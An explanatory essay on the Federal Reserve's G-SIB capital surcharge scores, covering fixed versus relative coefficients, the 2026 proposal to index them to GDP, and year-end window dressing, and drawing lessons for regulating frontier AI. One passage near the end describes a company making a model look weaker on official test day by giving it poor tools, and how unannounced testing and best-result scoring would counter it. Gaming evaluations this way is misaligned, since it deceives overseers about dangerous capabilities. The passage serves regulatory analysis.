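The fixed score exists only in the United States. It leaves out how hard a bank is to replace and instead counts short-term wholesale funding, such as large loans that lenders can quickly withdraw. For the other four categories, the bank multiplies its own dollar figures by coefficients that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) calculated from world totals for 2012 and 2013. The coefficient for size, for example, comes from a world total of €67.7 trillion, converted at $1.335 to the euro:

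0.20 ÷ $90.4 trillion × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 44 points per trillion dollars

The 0.20 is the category's weight, and the final 2 is there because the Fed doubled the scores. A bank with $1 trillion in exposures gets 44 points for size, no matter how large its rivals are, until the Fed changes the coefficient.

Each bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges. A 2015 white paper from the Federal Reserve estimated scores for the eight American banks above the cut-off. The table shows four of these banks, with the resulting surcharges under the 2015 rule.

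| Bank | Relative score | Surcharge | Fixed score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 473 | 2.5% | 857 | 4.5% |
| Bank of America | 311 | 1.5% | 559 | 3.0% |
| Goldman Sachs | 248 | 1.5% | 585 | 3.0% |
| State Street | 146 | 1.0% | 275 | 1.5% |

Bank of America ranks above Goldman Sachs on the relative score and below it on the fixed one, because the scores count different things.

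### If every bank doubles in size

An invented bank has a relative score of 270 and a fixed score of 580. Of the fixed score, 420 points come from the four categories that both scores share and 160 come from short-term funding. In the imagined case, every bank in the world then grows to have twice as much of everything.

The bank's share of each total is the same as before, so its relative score is still 270. In the fixed score, the 420 points become 840. The funding part stays at 160, because the Fed currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, and both have doubled. The fixed score rises to 1,000, and the resulting surcharge rises from 3 to 5 per cent.

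If the bank's risk-weighted assets grew from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, its extra capital would rise from $30 billion to $100 billion. Under the relative score alone, the surcharge would stay at 1.5 per cent, so the extra capital would rise from $15 billion to $30 billion.

Whether the bank has become more dangerous depends on what happened to the economy. If prices doubled and nothing else changed, its failure would do no more real damage than before, but if the economy stayed the same size, its failure could do roughly twice as much. The next table covers only the four shared categories, and each score starts at 100. The last column shows a fixed score whose coefficients fall as the economy grows.

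| What doubles | Relative score | Fixed score | Fixed score, indexed to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank and the economy | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Every bank, but not the economy | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| This bank alone (2% of the world total at the start) | 196 | 200 | 200 |

The fixed score fails in the first row and the relative score fails in the second. The indexed score gives a sensible result in all three rows, provided the size of the economy is the right thing to compare a bank with.

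### Why the Fed fixed the coefficients

The Fed's original proposal, in December 2014, used yearly world totals for both scores. Several commenters objected that a bank could reduce its risk without lowering its score. If every bank cut its derivatives by a fifth, no bank's share would change. They also complained that a strong dollar made American banks look more important than they were. They asked for fixed dollar amounts or something similar.

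A July 2015 staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2015) explains that the Fed switched the second score to fixed measures so that banks could predict their scores, plan their capital and benefit from their own cuts whatever their rivals did. The Fed kept the relative score to decide which banks face the surcharge and to set its minimum, partly because that score is less sensitive to general economic growth.

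The Fed knew that growth would push up the fixed scores. It decided against adjusting them automatically, because that would raise the scores in a recession and make banks hold more capital when the economy was weakest. Instead, it promised to review the coefficients periodically.

For several years the two scores mostly moved together. They diverged after 2019, when the pandemic and the government's response made the banks' balance sheets grow unusually fast. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, the fixed scores of the eight banks rose by 18 per cent in total between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their relative scores fell by 3 per cent. The Fed thinks some of the rise in the fixed scores reflects economic growth rather than greater danger.

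The difference now costs some banks a lot. Migliorato (2025) reported in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* that JPMorgan's American surcharge was double the international one. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that by December 2026 the gap between the two surcharges was the widest on record, and six American banks faced a higher surcharge under the American rules.

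The industry had asked for fixed amounts in 2015 but later objected that they had become outdated. In a comment letter in June, two trade groups, the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026), called the 2015 rule "methodologically flawed", partly because its coefficients did not account for more than a decade of economic growth.

### The proposal to index them

The Fed's 2026 proposal would divide the coefficients for the four shared categories by 1.2, a cut of about 17 per cent. It would then adjust all the coefficients every year in line with nominal GDP (the size of the economy, not adjusted for inflation), so a bank that grew as fast as the economy would keep the same score.

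The Fed also asked for views on indexing to consumer prices, which would be stricter. If a bank and the economy both grew by 5 per cent a year for ten years, and prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the bank's score from the shared categories would change as follows.

| Adjustment | Change in score after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | +63% |
| Consumer prices | +21% |
| Nominal GDP | 0% |

To address its earlier concern about recessions, the Fed would use three-year averages of GDP and leave the coefficients unchanged when average growth was negative. The automatic adjustment could therefore only lower the coefficients, a one-way bias like the FRONTIER Act's.

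The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the banks, thinks the initial cut is much too small. Its paper *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* puts economic growth since the end of 2012 at 91 per cent, and the Forum wants the coefficients to reflect all of it, which would cut them by about 48 per cent. According to Risk.net's analysis, *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, indexing the coefficients to GDP from 2015 would have cut them by 39.4 per cent by 2025. That would have taken 1,433 points off the banks' scores, compared with 606 under the Fed's one-time cut.

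These figures are so far apart because the Fed uses two different comparisons. It based the one-time cut on how far the fixed scores had outgrown the relative ones, which compare American banks with other large banks. The yearly adjustment would compare American banks with the American economy. The lobby is right that this is inconsistent, but using GDP throughout would restore the 2015 standard, which may have been too lenient. Opponents of the cut argued that capital requirements should go up, because the damage that the failure of one of these banks would do to the economy keeps growing.

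The banks also disagree with each other about how to measure short-term funding. The Fed wants to count it as an absolute amount instead of dividing it by risk-weighted assets, because a bank can currently lower its funding score by adding risky assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns. AI companies would probably split in the same way over any formula that decided which of them was ahead.

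Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the new surcharge rules soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December. Together with other planned changes to capital rules and stress tests, the proposals would lower core capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 per cent, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

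### Shrinking at the end of the year

Both scores currently use many figures from a single day, 31 December, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days. The Fed cites several studies that found signs of this among American and foreign banks. In one, Berry, Khan and Rezende found that American banks subject to the surcharge cut their derivatives at year end by more than other banks did. These temporary reductions can also disrupt the markets where banks lend to each other.

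The Fed's remedy is to average daily or monthly figures over the year. If a bank holds $10 trillion of derivatives on 245 business days and $7 trillion on the last five, its year-end figure is $7 trillion but its average is about $9.9 trillion.

An AI company could similarly make a model look weaker on the day of an official test, for instance by giving it poor tools. Repeated tests at unannounced times would make this harder. But a regulator should record the model's best result rather than its average, because an attacker needs the dangerous ability to work only once.

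### What carries over to AI

The doubling example also applies to AI. If every leading model became able to help a novice make a biological weapon in the same year, their order and the gaps between them might not change, and a regulator who looked only at relative scores would then miss the new danger.

Adding a fixed rule doesn't solve this if a relative rule decides who has to follow it. A bank with a relative score of 100 still scores 100 after every bank has doubled in size. That is below the threshold of 130, so the bank still doesn't have to calculate its fixed score. The absolute capability levels in the EU's Code of Practice have the same weakness.

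A relative rule also needs data from organisations that aren't leaders, and someone has to decide which ones must report. The Basel Committee uses a fixed size threshold in euros, so even its relative system contains a fixed number that goes out of date. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, describes a plan to raise the threshold to €350 billion, which would cut the additional group of reporting banks by 60 per cent.

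Fixed numbers need regular revision, and the Fed's record on this is poor. It promised periodic reviews in 2015 but still hadn't changed the coefficients by early December 2026. Bowman told Congress that some of the Fed's other dollar thresholds had gone four decades without an update. Banks could tolerate the delay because the economy took more than a decade to grow by 91 per cent. Training compute for the largest AI models has recently grown about fivefold a year, a pace at which it increases by 91 per cent in five months. An AI regulator would need a set date for each revision and the power to make it without years of consultation.

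Indexing is harder to copy, because it requires a suitable measure to index to. The Fed calls systemic risk "inherently a relative concept", which is reasonable for banks, since a larger economy can absorb a larger failure. The obvious AI counterpart, an index of what the leading models can do, is less suitable because better models don't by themselves make people less vulnerable to a disease. An index of defences would be a closer equivalent to GDP, but nobody publishes one.

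The Fed also had an easier time choosing its cut-off. In its 2015 estimates, the eighth-ranked American bank scored 146 and the ninth scored 51, so any cut-off between those scores would have covered the same eight banks. The leading AI models are much closer together, so an AI regulator may find no such gap.

Bank data are far from perfect, but supervisors can check them. Banks have to validate their own figures, the reporting forms include automatic checks, and the Basel Committee's staff send odd-looking numbers back to the national supervisor. Some banks have had to resubmit their data after inspections. American banks complained in 2015 that they couldn't tell whether foreign figures were reliable, even though many countries required banks to publish them. By contrast, AI companies keep the test results of their unreleased models secret.

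Banks also report in money, so a bank with twice the exposures has twice as many dollars at stake. AI capability has no agreed unit. Training compute is measured in operations, but no one knows how many points of danger to assign to each 10^25 operations.
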